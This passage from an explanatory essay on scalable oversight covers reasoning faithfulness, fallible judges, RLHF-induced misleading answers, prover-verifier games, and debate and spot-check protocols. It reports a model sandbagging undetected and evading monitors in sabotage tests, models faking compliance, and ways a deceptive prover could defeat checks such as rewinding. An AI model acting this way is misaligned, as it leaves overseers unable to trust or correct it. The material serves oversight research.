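In the 4-billion-parameter model, the answer changed as predicted for 76.9% of the steps. Doing the same at random places in the text changed it about 11% of the time, and altering the underlying fact in the prompt changed it 83% of the time. So most of the steps carried information to the answer. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the answer changed as predicted for 54.8% of the steps overall, and this share fell from 68% for two lookups to 30% for six.

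Researchers more often test faithfulness by editing the written text and seeing whether the answer changes. For the larger model, this gave a score of 88.2%, but it overstated the effect by about 11 percentage points on matched items, and by the most on the easiest questions. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane studied only artificial lookups in small models, so their percentages are weak evidence about the largest systems. But their results are a reason to treat scores from text editing as upper bounds.

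Even reasoning that faithfully records how a model reached its answer still wouldn't be a certificate, because the reasoning could contain a mistake. A certificate doesn't need to show how the model found the answer. The equation for 252 and 198 proves the answer whether the model used Euclid's algorithm, remembered the result or guessed.

Written reasoning is more useful for catching misbehaviour than for proving answers right. If a model's reasoning includes a plan to cheat, an overseer has something specific to investigate. But the absence of a written plan doesn't show that the model has none, just as passing a test doesn't show that a program has no bugs.

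This limitation matters more if models can control what they write. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra's system card calls the overall decrease in monitorability "substantial".

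These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they are much better evidence of what the model can conceal when told to than of what it conceals otherwise. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it says that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

Future models may leave even less written reasoning to read. Astra uses a looped transformer, which can repeat internal computation without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning steps become completely opaque. OpenAI says its results highlight the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

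## Verifiers that make mistakes and answers selected to pass

When an answer comes without a certificate, a person or a model has to judge it, and both make mistakes. The verifier for Satisfiability never accepts an assignment that fails a clause, but a person reviewing code sometimes approves a bug. So does a learned judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to rate answers.

A wrong answer can get past a fallible judge by luck. It can also get past because someone produced many answers and kept the ones that passed, because someone trained a system to write answers that pass, or because the system is trying to deceive the judge. These cases need separate treatment, because a judge that handles one well may fail badly in another.

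### How much an approval is worth

Suppose a share p of the answers are right. The judge accepts right answers at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f, the false acceptance rate. Then pt of all answers are both right and accepted, and (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Take 10,000 answers of which 1% are right, and a judge with t = 95% and f = 5%. It accepts 95 of the 100 right answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 95 of the 590 accepted answers are right, about 16%, even though the judge's verdict is correct for 95% of all the answers. If f is 0.1%, the judge accepts about 10 wrong answers, and about 91% of the accepted ones are right. The table gives the result for other values of p, with t still at 95%:

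| Answers that are right | Accepted answers that are right, f = 5% | Accepted answers that are right, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 49% |

Tests of judges can hide this problem. Chen and colleagues used balanced sets of right and wrong candidates to measure how well models judge, and they point out that precision drops sharply as right answers become rare. A judge with f = 5% looks excellent on a balanced set, but its precision is lower on hard problems, where most answers are wrong and people most need help.

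A more capable system changes both p and f. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found on three programming benchmarks that false acceptance rates rise with the ability of the model that writes the answers. For verifiers that give scores, Iyengar attributes the rise to the placement of the acceptance threshold, so moving the threshold might offset it. A higher f also doesn't necessarily make approvals less reliable. If p goes from 20% to 60% while f triples from 5% to 15%, the share of accepted answers that are right still rises from 83% to 90%. But on problems the system almost never solves, p stays near zero and the higher f only lets more mistakes through.

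### Trying until something passes

If a judge has a 5% chance of accepting any particular wrong answer, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 independent wrong answers is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

If a verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability f = 0.1%, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is about 10% after 100 independent tries and 95% after 3,000. For an exact verifier f is zero, so nobody gains anything by submitting more wrong answers.

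More tries also produce more right answers, so the net effect takes some working out. Iyengar derives it for a system that makes n independent tries at a problem and submits one of the accepted answers at random. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the judge accepts any one answer, the system submits a right answer with probability

(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the second is the chance that the judge accepts any answer. With p = 1%, t = 95% and f = 5%, the system succeeds about 7% of the time after 10 tries and 16% after 100. By then there is a 63% chance that at least one of its answers is right, but more tries cannot raise its success rate above 16%. Iyengar also proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most n × f. With ten tries and f = 0.1%, they lower it by at most one percentage point, so an imperfect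 judge can be good enough if people limit the number of tries.

Many systems instead submit the answer with the highest score, which works only if the very highest scores go to right answers. Suppose right answers never score above 9 out of 10, but one answer in 1,000 is wrong and scores 10. A system that picks the best of ten answers will almost never encounter one of these wrong answers, but a system that picks the best of 10,000 will almost always submit one, even though the judge is the same.

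### Typical inputs and chosen inputs

Worst-case results from complexity theory don't help much in estimating t and f. For example, a simple version of quicksort, a common sorting method, needs 499,500 comparisons for a list of 1,000 items that is already in order, but only about 11,000 on average for a list in random order. Similarly, an overseer who had a proof that no fast judge is right about every program couldn't use it to work out how often a reviewer errs on the programs that people actually submit.

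The average is just as misleading if somebody chooses the inputs. Anyone who wants to slow down a website that uses this version of quicksort can send it lists that are already in order.

A judge's average accuracy has the same weakness, because it describes only the answers used to measure it. Suppose a judge accepts 2% of wrong answers. If a system produces 1,000 wrong answers, tries them on a copy of the judge and submits the 20 that pass, the judge will accept all 20. Its false acceptance rate is 2% on the original 1,000 answers but 100% on those submitted.

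Averages can mislead even without selection. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them at least once. The measured solve rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. An overseer who applies an average p to one of those 44 will trust approved answers that are nearly all wrong.

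### Combining weak judges

Asking several judges helps if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges. Even if each judge accepted half of all wrong answers, only about 14% would fool that many if the judges' mistakes were independent, so the judges evidently tended to accept the same wrong answers.

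When judges share mistakes, a majority vote can make approvals less reliable. Suppose half of all answers are right, and each judge accepts a right answer 95% of the time. Half of the wrong answers are obviously wrong and always rejected, while the rest are plausible and each judge accepts them 80% of the time. With a single judge, 70% of the accepted answers are right. The majority of a very large panel accepts all the right answers but also all the plausible wrong ones, so the share falls to 67%. Iyengar proves that adding judges makes approvals less reliable whenever it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Real model judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

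Giving better judges more weight is a partial remedy. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, tried this with 33 judges and reward models, which are models trained to score answers. Individual judges' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. A weighted combination beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points, but finding the best weights required knowing which answers were right.

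Their system, Weaver, estimates the weights mostly from how often the judges agree. In a simple case, half of the answers are right, and each of three judges beats chance, is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and makes mistakes independently of the others. If judges A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, then their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. With Weaver, Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, slightly more than the 86.7% of OpenAI's o3-mini.

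That is a large gain from individually weak judges. But the calculation assumes the judges are independent, and it can't distinguish judges that agree because they are right from judges that are all fooled by the same answers. Weaver evidently works on benchmarks despite some shared errors, but it would do worse on answers selected to fool all the judges at once.

### Measured generation-verification gaps

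Optimists about oversight hope for a large generation-verification gap, meaning that models judge answers better than they write them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the same term for something close to the opposite. Their gap is how often at least one of a model's answers is right minus how often the judges pick a right one, so a large gap means that the judges are poor.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, use the term in the usual sense and distinguish three kinds of gap. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and recalling it. A computational gap is the kind that P versus NP concerns. Davidson and colleagues call this gap provable, but for problems in NP it is still a conjecture. An aesthetic gap exists when someone can recognise great prose but can't write it. For example, Motwani and colleagues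 got an improvement by letting a model choose among its own stories.

Davidson and colleagues studied the gap between recognising and producing facts by training eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them, and with more training the gap closed in most cases. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the original ones collapsed, but the ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

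The researchers also changed some of the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but as judges they accepted both the old and new answers. An overseer who used such a model to check facts would wrongly accept many outdated claims.

Larger commercial models behaved similarly with real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled the score 50% of the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. This difference arises partly because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but hardly ever on a basketball score. Even so, if half of the proposed scores were right, 87% of those GPT-5.4 accepted would be right. That figure is for scores the researchers had altered, and the model might be worse at rejecting its own wrong scores.

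The gap was small for facts that many sources cover, such as recent share prices, because the models could both recall and recognise them. Letting the models reason for longer didn't close the gap for other facts, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. Reasoning did help GPT-5.1 with the word lists that Chen and colleagues used, probably because it lets a model apply a rule it has been given, though it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

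Checking an answer can also be harder for a model than generating it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models generated correct answers that they could not reliably distinguish from wrong ones. Such a model would gain little from checking its own work.

All of these gaps compare how well a model judges answers with how well it produces them, but an overseer is weaker than the system it judges. A weak model that judges better than it writes may still be misled by a strong system. Davidson and colleagues found that smaller versions of commercial models had larger gaps than the full versions, but had lost more of their ability to reject wrong statements than of their ability to accept right ones. This is a concern because people who want a cheap judge are likely to use these smaller models.

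### Training that rewards convincing answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback selects answers on a much larger scale than picking the best of ten. Developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train a language model to get high scores from it. If people consistently overrate some kinds of answers, the language model can learn to write more of them.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites evidence that human raters tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which such preference data changes a model's behaviour.

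Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF also makes wrong answers harder to recognise. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one based on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general ratings of chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

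Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgments, and they didn't know which answers came from the trained models. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Change in overall approval |
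|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models gave right answers hardly any more often than before. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that in the case with general ratings, correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. Suppose half of the answers are right and people accept 80% of those. If f, the share of wrong answers they accept, rises from 41.0% to 65.1%, the share of approved answers that are right falls from 66% to 55%.

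The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' work, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Wen and colleagues found that the trained question-answering model gave more consistent arguments and more believable evidence for wrong answers, and that the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. Models trained on actual correctness instead became more accurate and misled people far less often.

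Researchers often cited this study as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models for the story questions never received the stories. The language model received only the beginning of each story, which wasn't enough to determine the answer for about 86 to 88% of the questions. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to argue persuasively.

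Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general ratings, but used a newer model and supplied the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. They re-ran only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They also accept that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

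*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that cutting off long inputs is common in practice, and that hiding the stories from the reward model imitated people who have no time to read them. They still regard the result as unintended deception, but grant that people can disagree about where to draw the line.

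The critique greatly weakens the study as evidence about normal training. It doesn't invalidate the human measurements, because the evaluators had the stories and still accepted many more wrong answers from the model after its training. The most defensible conclusion is that if the source of the reward can't tell whether an answer is right, training can produce answers that also fool people who have more information but little time.

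### Training for answers that a weaker judge can check

If training can make wrong answers more convincing, it may also be able to make right answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, attempted this with school mathematics problems. They used a large model as the prover and a much smaller one as the verifier, and repeated three steps:

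1. Using an answer key, train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. Train the prover in two roles. As a helpful prover it earns the most for right solutions that convince the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover for wrong ones that do.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew so strange that people with 45 seconds to check each one did noticeably worse. When they trained provers against the verifier instead, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgments. People became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially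 flawed.

The verifier also became harder to fool. After the first round, none of three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fourth round. This soundness is weaker than complexity theory's because it covers only similar provers that make a limited effort, while interactive proofs can guarantee soundness against any prover.

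Making answers easier to check lowered accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. According to Kim and Lee's summary in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), the checkable model solved about 60% of the problems, and the model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. The solver alone got 57.0% of the problems right, and the two together got 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the older method got only 22.3%.

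So the tax may not be inherent in checkable answers. But Kim and Lee used small models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also suggest that the older method may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof.

Both methods need an answer key during training. They could still help with unsolved problems if the trained models also wrote checkable solutions to those, but neither study tested this.

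### Deliberate deception

Training can make a model's wrong answers convincing even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. A model that is trying to deceive could recognise the right answer, submit a wrong one and choose the errors that a particular judge is least likely to notice. The judge's false acceptance rate on honest mistakes therefore gives no upper limit on how often such a model would succeed.

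Detectors that catch deliberately planted deception may miss misleading answers that arise unintentionally. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at identifying bad programs from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code, but it did no better than chance on programs from Wen and colleagues' own model, whose errors were not deliberately planted.

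It is unclear whether training on human preferences makes models more deceptive. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examined how often models fake compliance with a request instead of complying or refusing. In a comparison of six models, faking was slightly less common after preference training than after training on examples, but chance could easily have produced the difference. With so few models, the comparison could also easily have missed a real effect in either direction. Among reasoning models, the larger ones seemed to fake more often.

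## Interactive proofs and debate as ways to check longer work

A judge can find what a deceptive system has hidden in its answer more easily by asking questions than by only reading it, because the system must commit to an answer before it knows what the questions will be. In complexity theory, a verifier who asks random questions can check even claims that probably have no short certificate, such as the claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment. But the classical method requires the whole task to be written as mathematics, and human judgment can't be supplied in that form. Most research on debate since 2018 has been an attempt to get around this problem.

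### How questions catch a lie

PSPACE is the class of decision problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both NP and coNP, and most theorists think it is larger than either. IP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time verifier can confirm yes answers by exchanging messages with a prover of unlimited computing power. Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, meaning that the two classes contain the same problems.

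The main idea already appears in a method for checking how many assignments satisfy a formula. Take the formula "x or y", which is true for three of the four assignments. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial

g(x, y) = x + y − xy

equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its four values add up to 3. The polynomial also has values at other numbers, such as g(5, 7) = −23. These mean nothing as logic, but the verifier can use them to test the prover:

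1. The prover claims that the total is 3 and sends s(x) = x + 1, which is supposed to equal g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. Since s(5) = 6, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6.
3. The prover sends t(y) = 5 − 4y, which is supposed to equal g(5, y). The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = 5 + 1 = 6.
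4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7, and calculates g(5, 7) without help. The result is −23, which matches t(7).

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 4. It can't send x + 1, which would fail step 1, so it sends another line, such as 2x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line gives the wrong value at every x except possibly one. At x = 5 it gives 11 instead of 6, and the prover has to defend 11 with another false claim. This continues until the verifier calculates g and sees that the values don't match. The prover avoids detection only if the verifier happens to pick a point where the false and true polynomials agree. The verifier can make this as unlikely as it wants by choosing from a larger set of numbers.

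A formula with 100 variables takes 100 such rounds, although it has 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. If the prover can defend a total of 0, the formula is almost certainly unsatisfiable. Shamir's proof extends the method to formulas that alternate between "there is an x" and "for every y", which can express any problem in PSPACE. It turns "for every" into multiplication and "there is" into a similar operation, and adds steps that keep the polynomials short. The verifier's work stays small, but an honest prover may have to add up all 2¹⁰⁰ terms.

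### A debate, move by move

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using two provers who argue for opposite answers. Here is a small debate about this formula:

(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or z)

Alice claims that there is an x such that, whatever y is, some z makes the formula true. Bob denies it. Alice chooses the values that she says exist, and Bob chooses the one that is supposed not to matter:

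1. Alice sets x to true.
2. Bob sets y to false. This is his best try, because y = true would make the formula true for either z.
3. Alice sets z to false.
4. The judge checks the three clauses. All of them hold, so Alice wins.

Suppose Alice had instead claimed that there is an x for which the formula is true whatever y and z are. Bob would then choose both y and z. If Alice sets x to true, he sets y to false and z to true, and the second clause fails. If she sets x to false, he sets both y and z to false, and the first clause fails. Her claim is false, so she loses whichever value she picks for x.

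This tree of moves has eight end positions, but a debate with 100 moves has 2¹⁰⁰, and the judge still examines only one of them. Debates with a single move can settle exactly the problems in NP, since that move is the certificate. Every further turn adds another "for every" or "there is" to the question being decided. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the input, optimal debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. It can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner by exploring the tree one branch at a time and reusing the same memory.

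In a debate about real work, the moves would be statements. Alice might defend a research report, and Bob might object to one of its calculations. Alice might then break that calculation into parts until their disagreement is narrow enough for the judge to settle directly.

All this assumes that both sides play perfectly. Alice has to know that z = false is the right reply, and in a long debate, finding the right reply can take a search too long to carry out. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) acknowledges that training can't converge to a precise equilibrium, so real debaters would only approximate the optimal ones.

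Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested debate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two agents saw an image that was hidden from the judge, a classifier trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. One agent argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in a debate. This was an early demonstration that competing agents can help a weak judge. But the judge was weak because it couldn't see the whole image, like judges in later experiments who can't read a source text, so the result provides little evidence about judges who lack computing power.

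### Human judgment as an oracle

A debate about a contract might end with the question of whether one paragraph is fair, which only a person can settle. Theorists therefore treat human judgment as an oracle that the computation can consult. A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold for any oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, which holds that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

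The method for counting satisfying assignments doesn't relativize, meaning it doesn't carry over to computations that can consult a black box. The verifier caught the lie by calculating the formula's polynomial at 5 and 7, which it could do because it had the formula. A lawyer's yes-or-no judgments are a black box and don't come with a polynomial to calculate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false once computations can consult a black box. Debate still works because the judge asks the black box only an ordinary question about the one position the debaters reached.

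Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol works efficiently for every computation with an oracle. For example, a computation might make a million yes-or-no queries to the oracle and output whether the number of yes answers is even. One false answer reverses the result, and a verifier that checks 10,000 of the answers has only a 1% chance of finding it. In a debate, an honest opponent goes through all million answers and points to the false one. The verifier could instead run the opponent's strategy itself, but *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that it would then have to make all of the opponent's oracle queries as well as its own.

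In Chen, Kalai and Xi's protocol, the verifier needs to query the oracle only once if its answers come from a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can evaluate at any point. A database can be extended into such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to do this for a person's judgment.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computing power, so it would hold even if winning honestly required a search that no real AI system could finish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols that avoid this problem. Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which require a human judgment. Alice writes out all the steps, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, consulting a person if necessary. An honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, which is not much more than it takes to do the task. The number of human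 judgments doesn't grow with T, and the guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

The number of human judgments a debate needs can be very large even if it doesn't grow with the length of the work. People don't always give the same verdict on the same question, so another version of the protocol treats each judgment as partly random. Alice states the probability of each step's outcome, and if Bob disputes one, the judge estimates it by repeated sampling. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reproduces this protocol with its constants. The judge takes 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150 times K, and K measures how strongly small errors in the steps can affect the result. Even if K is 1, that is about 20 million samples, and each could be a human judgment. A tighter analysis might reduce this number a lot, but the theorem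 as it stands doesn't show that people could feasibly judge such a debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also require the models to write out reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time. Bob can then find an error by going through the steps, but he may have no practical way to find one if Alice's argument refers to more steps than either debater could write out.

### Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

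Suppose Alice claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 1,000-digit primes. She divides the possible divisors up to its square root into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these sub-claims is false. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, but to identify the false sub-claim he would have to factor the number, which he can't do. If the rules require him to name a false sub-claim, he can only guess. He will almost certainly pick a true one, and Alice will win the rest of the debate by defending it truthfully.

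A judge could run the primality test here, but many claims have no such shortcut. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the general problem of obfuscated arguments, which both debaters know are flawed although neither can find the flaw. Questioning Alice doesn't help, because she doesn't know where the flaw is. The judge also can't side with Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because he could say that about any long argument, including a correct one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to give the result that a full examination would.

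In debate with cross-examination, a debater can question a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen how the argument developed. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose certificates can be exponentially long. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that obfuscated arguments remain possible even with cross-examination.

### Stable arguments

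Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Bob, now called the estimator, gives a probability that each sub-claim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a probability she thinks is wrong. For the million ranges, Bob could answer 99.9999% every time. None of these estimates is far off, and Alice can't find the flaw either, so she has no good estimate to attack.

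However, Bob might give the same estimates if all million sub-claims were true, and an honest Alice would then be stuck too. The protocol therefore guarantees success for a true claim only if Alice can support it with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. If every argument she can practically produce is unstable, the protocol rejects her true claim, sacrificing completeness to preserve soundness.

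In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out that prover-estimator debate is sound only on average over a set of questions, and that Bob's winning strategy can depend in complicated ways on Alice's. They designed a simpler protocol that handles the same class of problems and works on every individual question. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob either picks one to dispute or wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors.

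Their example is a claim that is true if a majority of the papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers meet this test. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of catching her. If she says that only 50 of the 99 papers meet the test, a single lie could decide the outcome, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can instead object that the argument is too sensitive.

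The saving is greatest when the sub-claims have sub-claims of their own. If every claim rests on 99 others and the debate goes five levels down, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. One debate follows a single path and catches a lie with probability at least (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 debates would reduce the chance of missing the lie to 1%. That is far fewer than 9.5 billion judgments, but still a lot of human work for one claim. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

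Their sensitivity rule also excludes long arguments in which every step has to be right, because one wrong step out of 1,000 would invalidate them. Many arguments that people rely on have this form.

### Spot checks on a single prover

Debate works only if one debater argues for the truth and is capable enough to refute the other. An overseer who doesn't trust any of the available models has no reason to assume this. For example, two copies of one model might both prefer the wrong answer.

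Chen, Kalai and Xi replace the truthful opponent with an assumption about the task. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. One of their protocols works like this:

1. The prover does the whole computation and records every question to the oracle, with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short code calculated from the entire record. It can't practically change any entry later without the verifier noticing.
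3. It proves that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. The oracle plays no part in this step, so standard cryptographic proofs can do it.
4. The verifier picks entries at random, asks the prover to reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle.

If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, so random checks are likely to find one. For ε = 1%, the chance that k checks all miss is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is about one third after 110 checks and 1% after 459. These figures are the same whether the record contains ten thousand answers or ten billion.

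The cryptography protects the verifier only against provers with realistic computing power. Chen, Kalai and Xi also give protocols that are sound against any prover, but the verifier then has to do much more work.

All of these protocols require the verifier to have a description of the computation, which it lacks the computing power to run itself. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open whether anything similar is possible for tasks that nobody knows how to do, which include much of the work that people would want from a more capable system.

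### Rewinding the prover

Unlike the provers of classical theory, an AI model may run on a computer that the overseer controls. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this control in place of cryptography. After the model has fixed its record of the computation, the verifier saves the model's state and asks about one entry. It then restores the saved state before asking about the next. The restored model has never received the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit it. Its answers are therefore effectively fixed in advance, even if it has unlimited computing power.

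Guan and colleagues tested the protocol using a classifier like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. Each query showed the classifier six pixels of a handwritten digit. The computation made many queries with random sets of pixels and reported whether a majority of the answers favoured a particular digit. The researchers ran it on 50 images and increased the number of queries from 256 to about 67 million.

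The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries to keep the chance of accepting a wrong result below one in a trillion, and this number hardly changed with the size of the computation. So few queries were enough because typically about 31% of the oracle's answers would have had to change to reverse the result. If changing 1% could reverse it, the same level of certainty would take about 2,800 queries.

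Although the protocol saved queries, the verifier became faster than doing the computation directly only at around seven million oracle queries. At 67 million, it took 12% as long. In these tests the oracle's answers were looked up in a table, which takes almost no time. If each answer required a person or a large model, the verifier would start saving time at a much smaller number of queries. The prover took about 60 times as long as the plain computation at the largest sizes.

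Guan and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, and they chose images for which the computation was robust. They note that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many sets of pixels. A prover becomes useful when the computation uses the answers in a more complicated way, such as choosing later questions based on earlier answers, but the experiment included no such case.

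The guarantee fails if the prover has any memory that the verifier doesn't rewind. A model that can write to a file, a database or another computer could record each question and read the record after the restart. An overseer would have to cut the model off from all such storage during the check, which is difficult when the model's work involves using tools and the internet.

### Robustness and a misplaced comma

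Chen, Kalai and Xi consider robustness a natural assumption when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a result that a few mistakes could reverse has little value. They suggest that repetition, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, can make many tasks robust. They haven't tested which real tasks qualify.

Like Brown-Cohen and colleagues, they give the example of training a model to write long legal contracts, a task that needs oversight and in which every passage has to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Suppose a contract has 5,000 sentences and one of them contains such a comma. The right verdict on the contract is "no", but a single wrong answer about that sentence would change it to "yes". The 459 checks that suffice for a robust computation have about a 9% chance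 of including the sentence. For a 99% chance, someone has to read 4,950 of the 5,000 sentences.

Having more lawyers judge each sentence makes the verdict on that sentence more reliable, but it barely makes the verdict on the whole contract more robust. If three lawyers judge each sentence and the majority decides, there are 15,000 answers, but two mistakes about the same sentence are still enough to get the contract wrongly approved. However many lawyers take part, changing about half of the answers on one sentence reverses the verdict on the contract, and those answers are never much more than 0.01% of the total.

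The overseer could answer an easier question, whether many of the sentences are bad, by checking a random sample. If 50 of the 5,000 sentences were bad, 459 random checks would find at least one about 99% of the time, so spot checks can catch careless work. But they can't rule out a single critical error, which is the kind a dishonest model would make.

Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken. This example has the same problem, because a verdict of no violation depends on every page.

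Debate works better for the contract because an opponent can read all 5,000 sentences and point to the comma, so the judge has to read only one sentence. An overseer of this kind of work therefore still needs an honest and capable opponent. Single-prover protocols avoid that need mainly for tasks where no single judgment matters much.

### Truthful debaters and fallible people

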